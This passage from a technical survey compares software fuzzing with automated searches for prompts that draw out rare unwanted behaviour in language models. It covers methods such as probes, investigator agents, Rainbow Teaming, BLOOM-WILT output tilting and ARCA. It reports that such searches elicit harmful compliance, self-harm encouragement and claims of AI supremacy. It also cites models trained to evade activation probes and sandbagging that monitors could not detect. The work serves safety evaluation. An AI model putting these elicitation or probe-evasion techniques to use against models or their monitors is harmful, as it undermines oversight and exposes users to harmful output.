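A prompt can raise the bound without making the behavior more frequent, by bringing the proposal model's answers closer to the wording the tested model would use. In the example with two responses, changing the proposal model raised the bound from 0.00063 to 0.0011 while the true rate stayed the same. Long responses are a particular problem because small differences between the models add up over many tokens. If each token is on average 0.1 nats less likely under the tested model than under the proposal model, a response of 200 tokens accumulates a penalty of 20 nats. This makes the bound about two in a billion, which might be far below the true rate.

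The tester also needs a proposal model that shows the behavior at all. Skapars and Manino had a similar problem with a related method, which mixes a model's own token probabilities with those it gives when instructed to show the behavior. The method may not work for one of their combinations of model and behavior, because the model refuses even when instructed, so the instructed probabilities give no guidance toward the behavior.

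### Reading the activations

A score can also come from inside the model before it has written a word. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The tester collects examples with and without some property, records the activations for each, and fits a set of weights w and a constant b so that

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a(x) + b))

is near 1 for examples with the property and near 0 for the others. Here a(x) is the list of activations at some layer, often at the last token of the prompt, and w · a(x) is their weighted sum. If this sum plus b is −3 for one prompt and −1 for another, the scores are 0.05 and 0.27. The model may give the same harmless answer to both prompts, but the probe still ranks the second one higher.

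This ranking takes one pass over the prompt. A judge would need the whole response first, so the model would have to run about 300 more steps to produce a 300-token answer. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a score read from activations before the model generates any text can guide a search effectively.

A probe measures whatever separated its training examples, which may not be the behavior. Suppose a tester trains a probe for invented citations, using mostly legal questions as positive examples and cooking questions as negative ones. The probe could score perfectly on similar examples by detecting legal subjects, and a search that follows it would produce prompts about law. Better-matched examples help, but for a rare behavior, the positive examples are what the tester is trying to find. The tester could take them from a proposal model, but that model may represent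 the behavior differently from the model being tested.

A probe applied at the end of the prompt is also limited because the model has not yet sampled any of its response. The probe can at best estimate a tendency, such as the elicitation probability p(x), and it may miss behavior that depends on what the model samples 200 tokens later.

Even an accurate probe can become inaccurate under search, because the search keeps the highest-scoring prompts, and some of these will score high for reasons unrelated to the behavior. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) summarizes a related experiment in which researchers trained models to produce harmful text while keeping the scores of such probes low. Some kinds of probe missed up to 89 percent of that text. The training changed the models' weights, whereas a prompt search leaves them fixed, so the figure doesn't transfer directly. But both optimize the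 probe's score instead of the behavior, so relying on a probe without regularly generating responses to check it would be unwise.

Some behaviors may be hard to detect from a model's internals. In a December 2025 auditing game listed in FAR.AI's *All Publications*, researchers looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Neither tests of the models' outputs nor simple methods based on their internals could consistently distinguish it from ordinary underperformance.

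### Could a search halve the space of prompts?

According to the theory behind the fuzzer MC2, searching N inputs takes about log₂ N queries with an oracle that always picks the better half of the search space. For the 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, that is about 332 queries. The search would take about 1,300 queries if the oracle were wrong a quarter of the time, and about 33,000 if it were wrong 45 percent of the time. The size of the space is therefore not an obstacle in itself, but nobody knows how to build such an oracle.

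In a program, the condition n > 50 holds for a whole range of inputs, so a region defined by a range of values can contain many hits or none. Splitting prompts by spelling, say by the first letter, produces halves unrelated to behavior. Adding the word "not" can reverse a model's answer, and two prompts in different languages can get the same answer without sharing a token. MC2 also relies on forcing runs down a path to the target, and a prompt search has no such path.

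Sampling can't make up for this when hits are rare. If one prompt in a million produces the behavior in one half and none does in the other, the tester needs about 3 million random prompts from the better half for a 95 percent chance of at least one hit. At the speed Skapars and Manino achieved, this one comparison would take about 130 days.

Several groups have tried to divide prompts by meaning instead. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of user queries, described in ordinary language, that lead a model to violate its intended character. The tool in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searches over attributes of prompts and gradually focuses on combinations that reliably produce a specified failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) builds a continuous space in which each point corresponds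 to a prompt, and narrows the search in stages toward the prompts that produce the most severe behavior.

How well this can work depends on how the prompts that produce the behavior are spread among all possible prompts. Suppose a tester describes prompts by 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the user is upset or asks about medicine, which gives about a million combinations. If prompts with an attribute led to the behavior 30 percent of the time and prompts without it 10 percent, about 60 samples of each would usually show which was better, and settling all 20 attributes would take about 2,400 samples. But if the behavior appears only when all 20 attributes have the right values, then even the half of the combinations with the right value for one attribute contains only one that works among 524,288, and samples from both halves will almost always score 0. The first case resembles the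 toy program that checks "bad!" one character at a time, and the second resembles a program that compares all four characters at once.

Some evidence suggests that real behaviors often have the more favorable arrangement, in which moderately bad prompts lie near worse ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails* tested ten open-weight models on two behaviors and two frontier models on one, over-generation. Each stage of narrowing led to more severe cases, as one would expect under this arrangement. However, this kind of search finds behaviors that have such a gradient, so its results can't show how many isolated ones it missed.

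## Where do new candidate prompts come from, and how is the search budget divided among them?

AFL's random edits, such as bit flips and block deletions, work well on binary files, where changing one byte can alter a length field and make the program take a different branch, but they work poorly on prose. Flipping one bit of the letter "e" in the usual encoding of English text gives d, g, a, m, u, E, a percent sign or an invalid byte. The result is usually a typo, and a language model mostly answers a question containing a typo as it would the original.

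Changing a prompt's meaning takes several edits that fit together. To turn "my friend" into "my doctor", a fuzzer must replace six letters, and a random six-letter string is "doctor" about once in 309 million tries. The fuzzer could get there one letter at a time only if the half-changed words scored better than the original, and there is no reason to expect that of "doiend". Deleting a random block of text tends to cut a sentence off in the middle of a word. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) ports the AFL loop directly to safety testing but replaces its random edits for this reason. Nonsense can still elicit behaviors, but an auditor learns little from it about what ordinary users will encounter.

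### Rewriting, recombining and generating

A second language model can change the meaning of a prompt in one step. The tester gives it a seed and asks for a variation, such as the same question from a doctor, in another language, or late in a long conversation, and gets back a grammatical prompt. The rewriting model can also take the target's last response and the judge's score as input, which random mutation cannot use.

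Fuzzers also splice parts of two seeds together. With prompts, this works well when the parts are features rather than runs of characters. For example, a new prompt can take its subject from one seed and its tone and format from another.

A tester can also train a model to write prompts from scratch. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompt generators by what they learn from the target. Some use only prior knowledge, as when a researcher writes a fixed set of tests. Some learn offline, from responses the target gave to other people's prompts. Others learn online by querying the target with their own prompts and adjusting to the results.

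Their own online method uses reinforcement learning. On each turn of a conversation, the generator writes a short strategy and then a message that carries it out, because the number of possible conversations grows too fast to search over messages alone. After a few thousand queries, an average of 45 percent of its conversations made the target retract a correct answer when challenged. In two other tasks, the target failed to remember details from earlier turns in 19 percent of conversations and failed to refuse harmful requests in 77 percent. Existing test sets found few failures or none. Models released within a year of one such test set, from February 2024, scored almost perfectly on it. A fixed test set, like a collection of old crashing inputs, can show that a known bug has returned but seldom finds a new one.

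### Working backward from a response

The investigator agents of Li and colleagues learn from the target model over three stages of training, first offline and then online. Each investigator receives a target response y and writes a prompt x intended to produce it.

The first stage uses the fact that finding a prompt for a given response is hard, while getting a response to a given prompt takes one run of the model. Li and colleagues run the target on a large number of existing prompts, a million in one experiment, and record the responses. They then train the investigator to predict each prompt from its response. This teaches it to write prompts on the right subject, but the target often has at most a small chance of giving the exact response to them.

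The second stage, direct preference optimization, corrects this. The investigator writes several prompts for the same response, and the target's own probabilities show which of them makes the response likelier. From each pair, training takes the better prompt x⁺ and the worse prompt x⁻ and increases

ln σ( β ln [q(x⁺ | y) / q₀(x⁺ | y)] − β ln [q(x⁻ | y) / q₀(x⁻ | y)] ),

where q is the investigator, q₀ is a copy from before this stage, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The expression rises as the investigator becomes more likely to write the better prompt and less likely to write the worse one. With a larger β, it levels off after smaller changes, which keeps the investigator closer to where it started.

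Preference optimization on its own tends to settle on one trick, often a prompt that simply asks the target to repeat the text. The third stage pushes the investigator away from tricks it already knows. It is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from optimization theory that builds a solution as a weighted average of simpler ones. In each new round, the reward for a prompt is

ln p(y | x) − λ ln q̄(x | y),

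where p is the target and q̄ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. Suppose λ is 0.5. A request to repeat the text gives ln p(y | x) = −2, and the earlier investigators would write that request with a log-probability of −20, so its reward is −2 + 10 = 8. A prompt of a new kind does worse at producing the text, at −8, but the earlier investigators would hardly ever have written it, at −40. Its reward is −8 + 20 = 12, so it wins.

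Li and colleagues tested the three stages on 4,096 texts that the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, had produced from known prompts. The scores in the table are log-probabilities of the target text, so higher is better. Entropy measures how varied the prompts are.

| Investigator | Average score | Score of the best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
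| Round 1 (preference optimization) | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Round 2 | −1.41 | −1.07 | 2.58 |
| Round 3 | −1.26 | −0.89 | 1.66 |
| Round 4 | −1.02 | −0.60 | 1.09 |
| All four rounds together | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

For a passage about the red panda, the round 1 prompt was nearly a copy of the passage, while the round 2 prompt listed the animal's names, size and weight. The combined investigator's prompts score worse on average than those from round 1, but its best prompt scores better. A search keeps only its best candidates, so a varied set of prompts can be more useful than a uniform one even if its average score is lower.

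Rubric elicitation, where the target is a description instead of an exact text, adds a step. One investigator writes a response that fits the description, and a second writes a prompt to elicit that response. In an early test, optimizing prompts directly against the description scored −1.13 on how well responses fitted it, the same as supervised training. The two-step version scored higher, at −0.70, probably because the second investigator had an exact text to target and therefore a precise objective to optimize.

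Li and colleagues used this method to look for hallucinations. They took 3,600 common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA question set and tried to make the model endorse each one. For the belief that red capes anger bulls, the investigator generated a question about the visual and auditory cues matadors use, and the model answered that the cape's color stimulates the bull's instinct to charge. With 25 prompts per misconception, the full method succeeded on 85.2 percent of them. They also took 3,804 descriptions from a manual of mental disorders and looked for responses in which the model seemed to have the symptoms, such as intrusive thoughts that it tried to suppress through repeated actions. The success rate for these descriptions was 80.7 percent.

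Most of that success came from the first stage. Supervised training alone reached 81.7 percent on hallucinations and 75.5 percent on the symptoms. Pooling the prompts of three rounds raised the hallucination figure to 93 percent, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that different strategies suit different targets. But pooling also tripled the number of attempts, which would have raised the rate somewhat even without new strategies. Some hits are also doubtful, such as one in which the model played along with a dramatic first-person account of turning into a vampire.

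After too many iterations of preference optimization, the investigator began to write gibberish, and the Frank–Wolfe rounds brought little improvement after about the fourth. The method's main advantage is that most of the computation happens only once, during training. A trained investigator can take a new target response and write 25 candidates immediately, whereas an ordinary search would have to start over.

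### Searching over kinds of question

An investigator's best prompt may depend on its exact wording, and perhaps no user will ever type it. Rahn and colleagues therefore search for categories of queries, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If one query in 100,000 falls into a category and the model misbehaves on 30 percent of those, that category alone will produce 3,000 violations a day in a service that answers a billion queries daily.

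To keep the queries realistic, one method trains two generators on 1.4 million real user queries and a list of ten attributes that a language model wrote for each. One generator writes categories, and the other writes queries that belong to a given category. For each principle that the model should follow, such as not claiming to have a life history, a reward model is trained to score how badly a response violates it. A category's score is the average over 16 queries with one response each. An optional filter gives the lowest score to queries that openly ask for the violation.

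Category-Level RL, one of the two search algorithms, trains the category generator by reinforcement learning. It draws categories in pairs, scores both, and makes the higher-scoring one more likely. The query generator stays fixed, so the search can't drift into strange wording.

Query-Category Iteration leaves all the models unchanged and looks much more like a fuzzer:

1. Start with queries from random categories and keep the five that led to the worst violations, along with the responses.
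2. Ask a strong language model what these five have in common, as a list of five attributes.
3. Write 240 new queries. Forty come from random categories, forty from single attributes on the list, forty from pairs of attributes, and so on up to all five together.
4. Keep the five worst cases from the old and new queries combined, and return to step 2.

The third step returns to block deletion, but it removes one attribute from a list instead of a random stretch of characters. This leaves a sensible, broader category, whereas deleting random characters would ruin the sentence. Comparing the broader category with the original also helps show which attributes cause the behavior. Because early finds strongly influence the rest of a run, Rahn and colleagues run 15 of these searches in parallel.

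They compared both algorithms with random sampling of categories, allowing each search up to 102,400 queries to the target. The table gives the average score of the best category found for Llama 3.1 8B on four of the 12 principles. Scores are comparable only within a row. If one response scores 2 points higher than another, the model whose preferences trained the scorer would be expected to rate it worse 88 percent of the time.

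| The model should not ... | Random sampling | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| advocate AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| claim to have a life history | 2.32 | 9.99 | 9.55 |
| support illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| discriminate by religion | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |

Category-Level RL and Query-Category Iteration both beat random sampling on all 12 principles, and Category-Level RL scored higher than Query-Category Iteration on 11. Query-Category Iteration improves faster when the budget is small, so it may be the better choice when queries are expensive. The study covers seven models, but only Llama was tested on all 12 principles, and the comparison with random sampling covers four models.

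These comparisons ran without the filter. For a principle against abusive language, the best category that reinforcement learning found for GPT-4.1-Mini consisted of prompts that explicitly told the model to be rude and aggressive. The categories found by reinforcement learning also tended to collect attributes, sometimes ten or more, which made them almost as narrow as single prompts. The results were more interesting with the filter on. When users asked in Chinese for a timeline of technology over the coming centuries, Llama often predicted that AI would rule humanity. When they asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood. It is debatable whether the second is a violation, since a casual essay invites a fictional narrator.

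The budget of 102,400 counts only queries to the target, not the work of labeling 1.4 million queries and training the generators and reward models. An auditor can reuse the generators for every model and principle, so the omission matters less in a large audit than in a single test.

### Revising the strategy and tilting the output

BLOOM-WILT, by Skapars and Manino, needs no training. The first half of the method extends Bloom by having the auditor model, which plays the user, revise its strategy based on a judge's scores. The auditor writes down a new strategy before each attempt at a scenario and follows it in its later messages, so it doesn't have to reread every previous conversation at every turn.

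The second half of the method acts on the target's responses. At each step, the target computes its usual next-token probabilities p and a second set p′, which it would give if a hidden instruction told it to show the behavior. The next token comes from a distribution proportional to

p(token) · p′(token)^β.

Suppose a harmless word has probability 0.9 and a word that leads toward the behavior has probability 0.1. Under the instruction, their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. With β = 1, the products are 0.18 and 0.08, so the second word has probability 0.31 after normalization. With β = 2, its probability is 0.64. A floor excludes any token that the target would almost never choose by itself.

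Skapars and Manino tested four small models on eight behaviors and gave each method about the same computing time. The full method scored higher than repeated sampling with plain Bloom in 30 of the 32 combinations. On the self-harm test with Qwen3.5-4B, revising the strategy raised the average score from 51 to 66 percent, tilting alone raised it to 99.5, and the two together raised it to 100. Revision helped more on racial bias and self-preservation. Under plain Bloom, Qwen looked safer than Llama 3.2 3B by over 30 points on three behaviors, but under BLOOM-WILT the two looked equally unsafe. The same judge chose the best conversations and produced these scores, though the tilting methods kept their lead of about 40 points over the others when Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the auditor and judge.

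Tilting makes an example easier to find, but the behavior remains as rare as before under plain sampling. To match the score of one tilted response, plain sampling needed between 11 and 898 responses, with a median of 48.5. The time limit allowed eight rounds of plain sampling or five of tilting, so a tilted round took about 1.6 times as long, and the median saving in time is roughly thirtyfold. A response can consist of likely words and still be of a kind that the model seldom produces. Self-harm encouragement on Qwen needed 898 plain samples, even though the tilted responses there had a higher average probability per token than ordinary ones.

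### Choosing which prompt to try next

AFLGo divides its effort among seeds by their distance from the target and gradually shifts it to the nearest ones. Prompt searches more often borrow from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a fixed number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, while playing them all equally wastes plays on the bad ones.

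One standard answer is the upper confidence bound rule. After t plays in total, it picks the prompt with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the search has already used that prompt. Suppose that, after 1,000 responses, prompt A averages 0.30 over 400 uses and prompt B averages 0.20 over ten. Their values are 0.49 and 1.38, so the rule picks B. If B's average stays at 0.20, the rule returns to A once B has had about 170 uses. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) applies a rule of this type to a different audit, which checks whether a paid service really runs the model it advertises.

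The rule works poorly for rare behaviors scored as hit or miss. If one prompt succeeds 1 percent of the time and another 2 percent, each needs more than 200,000 uses before the bonus shrinks to the size of that difference. Until then, the rule splits the budget almost evenly between them. Graded scores help because they can distinguish two prompts long before either produces a hit.

A bandit also can't try every prompt even once. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, search more than 8 trillion combinations of text fragments with 10,000 trials. They train a small neural network to predict a combination's score, and the uncertainty of that prediction, from the meaning of the fragments. On each trial, they take 500 random combinations, use the network to draw one plausible score for each, and try the combination with the highest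 draw. This is Thompson sampling, which explores because an uncertain prediction sometimes produces a high draw. On one target, 25 percent of trials succeeded with random combinations, 36 percent with a version of the method that explored a lot, and 57 percent with one that explored less. The search can't reuse a combination that has succeeded, so the gain must come from generalizing to related ones.

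Guidance doesn't always improve a search. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a sampler that used an automatic signal of likely errors to choose variations of arithmetic and logic problems. It found real errors, but no more than uniform sampling did with the same number of queries. As with the directed fuzzers that LibAFL outperformed, finding errors is not evidence that the guidance helped.

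### Keeping the best prompt of each kind

Bandit rules have another weakness when the search also generates new prompts from old ones. Yu and colleagues point out that favoring the best seeds makes most new prompts descend from a few ancestors, so they resemble one another. An archive prevents this by comparing each prompt only with others of its kind.

The best-known example is from Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*. They adapted MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm from 2015, to prompts. Their archive is a grid with ten risk categories on one side and ten styles of request on the other, and each of its 100 cells holds one prompt. Each iteration has four steps:

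1. Pick a prompt at random from the grid, and pick a different cell to fill. The choice of cell favors those whose current prompts are weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell. Discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. Run the target on the new prompt.
4. Have a judge compare the response with the one from the cell's current prompt, several times and in both orders. The majority decides which prompt stays.

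The judge compares pairs because scores on a fixed scale eventually reach the maximum and then no longer distinguish a better prompt from a good one. Naming the cell in advance stops the rewriting model from returning to the subjects it writes about most often.

Samvelyan and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations, an average of 20 per cell. The search did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch, and also when it only improved prompts within their own cells. A prompt that works for one kind of request can evidently lead to one that works for another, much as a fuzzer's seed can lead to a bug far from the code that made the seed worth keeping. The grid also provides a kind of coverage, since an empty or weak cell shows where the search has not succeeded. But the tester has to define the cells, and the archive can't show what those definitions leave out.

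Later versions try to relax the fixed grid. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts with similar text into "species" and breeds prompts with their neighbors. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares another species-based search with *RainbowPlus* (2025), a successor to Rainbow Teaming. RainbowPlus's prompts covered a wider range of meanings, while the species formed tighter, more distinct clusters. Because these are different kinds of variety, a tester should decide which kind matters before comparing archives.

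### Why one response per prompt is not enough

A fuzzer can normally learn what a program does with an input from one run, because running it again gives the same result. A language model's responses to the same prompt can vary, so it may give four harmless responses and then a harmful one. If a prompt produces a harmful response with probability p, the chance that N independent responses are all harmless is (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.01, that chance is 95 percent with five responses and 22 percent with 150.

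Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured the effect of repeated sampling using 5,694 safety prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B failed at least once on 771 prompts when it gave five responses to each, and on 1,554 when it gave 150. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50 to 7.54 percent. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate but missed about half of the prompts that failed with 150.

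Some of those extra failures may be the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 500, and each prompt is sampled 150 times, it will flag at least one response for about a quarter of the prompts that produce only harmless responses. In a check of 200 responses, the automatic judge agreed with a human on 80 percent.

Giving every prompt 150 responses takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier to choose which prompts to test further. Trained only on first-round results, it used wording and meaning to rank the 4,923 prompts that had not failed in their first five responses. In the longer test, 40.8 percent of the top tenth failed, compared with 16.0 percent of the whole group, or 2.54 times the rate from choosing at random. On a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the top tenth failed at 1.87 times the random rate. A much simpler rule, which ranks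 prompts by their similarity to those already known to fail, did nearly as well, with factors of 2.40 and 1.68 on the two models. This is further evidence that failures cluster by meaning, which every method in this section relies on to some extent.

The ranking reduces the number of responses needed to find each failing prompt. Testing all 4,923 prompts 150 times each takes about 738,000 responses and finds 790 failing prompts, or roughly one per 930 responses. Testing only the top-ranked tenth takes about 74,000 responses and finds 201, or roughly one per 370. This misses the other 589 failing prompts, so the method suits an auditor who wants examples more than one who wants a complete list.

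### What a budget buys

Suppose a fuzzer runs a program 5,000 times a second, and a model-testing setup produces and judges ten responses a second. In 20 minutes, the fuzzer completes 6 million runs and the setup produces 12,000 responses. The table shows how much searching 12,000 responses allow.

| Use of each candidate | Candidates tested in 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| Program input, run once | 6,000,000 |
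| Prompt, one response | 12,000 |
| Prompt, 5 responses | 2,400 |
| Category, 16 queries with one response each | 750 |
| Prompt, 150 responses | 80 |

The assumed speeds vary widely in practice. Skapars and Manino could run only about 320 conversations in that time on their single workstation. A company with thousands of processors could run far more conversations, but also more fuzzers. At ten responses a second, the 102,400 queries that Rahn and colleagues allowed each search would take nearly three hours, while a fuzzer makes that many runs in about 20 seconds.

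The cost of a run determines how much effort a search should put into each candidate. If a run takes r seconds and succeeds with probability s, the average time per success is r/s. Suppose the search spends g extra seconds on preparing each candidate, which raises the probability to s′. The time per success becomes (g + r)/s′, so the preparation pays only if

s′/s > 1 + g/r.

If a language model takes 0.1 seconds to write a better candidate, that candidate must succeed often enough to make up for the added time. For the fuzzer, testing one candidate takes r = 0.0002 seconds, so the model's candidates must succeed more than 501 times as often as random mutations. For the prompt search, r is 0.1 seconds, and they need to succeed just over twice as often. If each prompt gets 150 responses, r is 15 seconds, and succeeding 0.7 percent more often is enough.

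This explains why the two fields use language models so differently. SeedSmith uses them once per target, to write the seeds, and then leaves the fuzzer to make millions of mutations, each of which takes little compute. BLOOM-WILT's auditor can revise its strategy before every conversation, but the search then depends heavily on the scenarios the auditor can generate. Skapars and Manino note that any others go untested, whereas random mutation, given millions of tries, sometimes produces an input that nobody would have thought to write.

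## Can gradients or constraint solvers find an eliciting prompt?

The fuzzer Angora estimates gradients by changing one input variable at a time and rerunning the program. A tester who has a language model's weights can get the gradients for a whole prompt at once. The model represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, can also compute them with respect to those numbers.

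### Ranking two million edits at once

Let L be a loss that the search tries to lower, such as the negative log-probability of a target response. If the prompt has token v at some position, the first-order estimate of what happens when token v′ replaces it is

L(v′) − L(v) ≈ (e_v′ − e_v) · ∇L,

where e_v and e_v′ are the two embeddings and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with e_v = (1, 2) and ∇L = (0.5, −1). A candidate at (2, 3) differs from v by (1, 1), so the estimate is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, an improvement. A candidate at (0, 1) differs by (−1, −1), and the estimate is +0.5.

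A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 2 million possible single-token swaps. Running the model on all of them would take 33 minutes at 1,000 prompts a second. However, one forward and one backward pass give the gradients at all 20 positions, and a matrix multiplication then ranks the swaps in a fraction of a second. The search runs the model only on the top-ranked swaps, whereas AFLGo mutates its inputs at random.

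The estimate is only reliable for small changes to the embedding, and replacing one token with another is never a small change. The estimate follows a straight line from the current embedding, while the real loss curves. Suppose the embedding is a single number z and the loss is (z − 1)². The current token is at z = 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. For a token at z = 1, the estimated change is −2 and the real change is −1. A token at z = 4 ranks first because its estimated change is −8, but choosing it would actually raise the loss from 1 to 9.

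### ARCA

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, built an auditing algorithm called ARCA around these estimates. ARCA searches for a prompt x and an output o together. The tester writes an auditing objective φ(x, o), for example a score that is high when the prompt is in French and the output is in English, and ARCA maximizes

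φ(x, o) + λ ln p(o | x),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. That term keeps the output close to what the model would really produce. If p(o | x) is above 0.5, each token of o must have had a probability above 0.5 when its turn came, so greedy decoding is certain to produce o.

ARCA changes one position at a time. It estimates the objective for every token in the vocabulary, computes the exact value for the highest-ranked ones, keeps the best, and moves to the next position. Two refinements make the estimates better:

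- ARCA averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens instead of using the gradient at the current one. In the example above, the slopes at 0, 1 and 4 are −2, 0 and 6, with an average of 1.33, which correctly puts the token at 4 last. (It also ranks the current token above the better one at 1, so the exact check is still necessary.)
- When ARCA changes a token of the output, the gradient shows how that token affects the ones after it, but not how likely the model is to produce it in the first place. For the last token the gradient is zero. ARCA therefore reads these probabilities directly from a forward pass.

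In one test, methods searched for prompts that make GPT-2 (762 million parameters) or GPT-J (6 billion) produce a given toxic comment of one to three tokens. On three-token comments, every method failed more often than it succeeded, perhaps because no prompt elicits some of them. Among comments that at least one run of any method elicited, ARCA's success rate on GPT-2 was 58 percent, compared with 29 percent for AutoPrompt, an older method that uses one gradient at the current token. The output was fixed, so the difference comes from ARCA's gradient averaging.

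In another test, the target was the name of each of the 100 US senators.

| Model and permitted prompts | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, any tokens | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2, lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J, any tokens | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J, lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

Some of the prompts exposed real errors, such as GPT-2 completing "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas. Many others were gibberish, and much of it consisted of capitalized words, which was the reason for the lowercase condition.

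ARCA's advantage was largest when the tester specified only a property of the output. When the task was to find a harmless prompt with a toxic completion, ARCA reliably found examples and AutoPrompt found none. Jones and colleagues scored toxicity by adding up scores for individual tokens, because when they used a neural classifier, the search found text that it misclassified. They note that failing to find a prompt doesn't prove that none exists.

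These models are very old, and work on elicitation has moved partly toward other methods, such as trained investigators that write whole prompts in ordinary language. Token-by-token editing also has a weakness that better gradients don't remove. A commenter on *Eliciting bad contexts* points out that enough optimization of the input can make a model produce more or less any text. A strange string that forces a bad output may therefore reflect only the amount of optimization. Another commenter suggests restricting the search to plausible inputs.

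### Trading strength for readable text

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, make readability part of the objective. Their target is a number inside the model, such as the activation of one neuron, or the lead of one output token over its nearest rival. The search maximizes

f(x) − λ · H(x),

where f is the target number and H is the prompt's average negative log-probability per token under a language model. A large λ gives readable prompts with a weak effect, and a small λ gives the reverse. No single value suits every target, so the algorithm keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round it makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token, with the gradient narrowing the choice to 512 tokens per position, and keeps the best variant for each λ. A run of 300 rounds tries about 77,000 prompts and takes around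 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

The table shows some of the results for getting Pythia-12B to predict "dog" as the next token. The prompts had 12 tokens and could not contain "dog". Perplexity is e^H, so a higher number means less natural text. Typical 12-token passages from the training data have a perplexity of about 40.

| Perplexity of the prompt | Probability of "dog" relative to its strongest rival |
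|---|---|
| 72 | 0.2 |
| 91 | 2.6 |
| 208 | 26 |
| 6,718 | 97 |
| 18,840 | 101 |

The prompt at 91 was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", which is odd but still language. Beyond 208, the text became about 90 times as improbable by this measure, but the effect grew only fourfold.

The method found inputs that would be hard to find by reading through data. One neuron responded to phrases such as "for example", and the search found that it also responded to misspellings like "exmaple" and to unnatural combinations of several such phrases. But the search often got stuck. Over 60 runs on that neuron from different random starts, the highest activation reached in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Thompson and colleagues attribute this to swapping one token at a time, especially where a word consists of two tokens. Changing either token alone ruins the word, so the search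 can't get from one word to another without passing through something worse. Random mutation has the same problem when turning "friend" into "doctor".

They also compared the search with an undirected alternative, scanning 100 million tokens of existing text. With each method, they looked for the text that moved the model's activations furthest in a randomly chosen direction. The search did better without a limit on perplexity, but the scan did slightly better when they counted only reasonably natural prompts. One scan can also cover thousands of targets, whereas each target needs its own search. A large collection of real prompts may therefore be hard to beat for an auditor interested in what ordinary users will encounter.

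Choosing what to maximize is also difficult. *Eliciting bad contexts* proposes finding the internal representation of a bad behavior and optimizing a prompt to activate it, but reports that no such approach has worked yet. In a comment on the post, a member of the fluent dreaming team describes training a copy of the model to misbehave, then searching for inputs that made the original behave like the copy. They report that this worked much better than targeting a fixed string. The copy has a similar role to the proposal model in the propensity bound.

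### Solving a network exactly

A constraint solver can also work on a neural network, at least a small one. Many networks use an operation called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Everything else in such a network is addition and multiplication by fixed weights. The whole computation is therefore a set of linear equations plus, for each ReLU, the condition that it is either on (output equals input) or off (output is zero).

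If we knew which ReLUs were on, we could find the input by linear programming. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, about 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a solver that avoids checking most of them. It belongs to the same SMT family that symbolic execution uses, and it extends simplex, the classic algorithm for linear programs. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input, fixes these mismatches as it goes, and considers the on and off cases separately only when that isn't enough. *Reluplex* tests the solver on networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, which were ten times as large as those earlier techniques could handle. If a network can violate a stated property, the solver returns an input that makes it do so, which for a language model would be the eliciting prompt.

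Bound propagation takes less computation and gives a less exact answer. It starts with a range of possible inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible result. Suppose x lies between −1 and 3, and a tiny network computes

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

The first term lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so y must lie between −2 and 3. These bounds are too loose to prove a property such as "y never exceeds 1.5", because they treat the two terms as independent when both depend on the same x. In fact, y never exceeds 1, since above x = 1 the two terms rise together and their difference stays constant. An exact solver would prove the property by checking the three possible on-off patterns. Modern verifiers combine elements of both methods. They propagate linear formulas instead of plain ranges, and split the problem into cases where the bounds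 are too loose.

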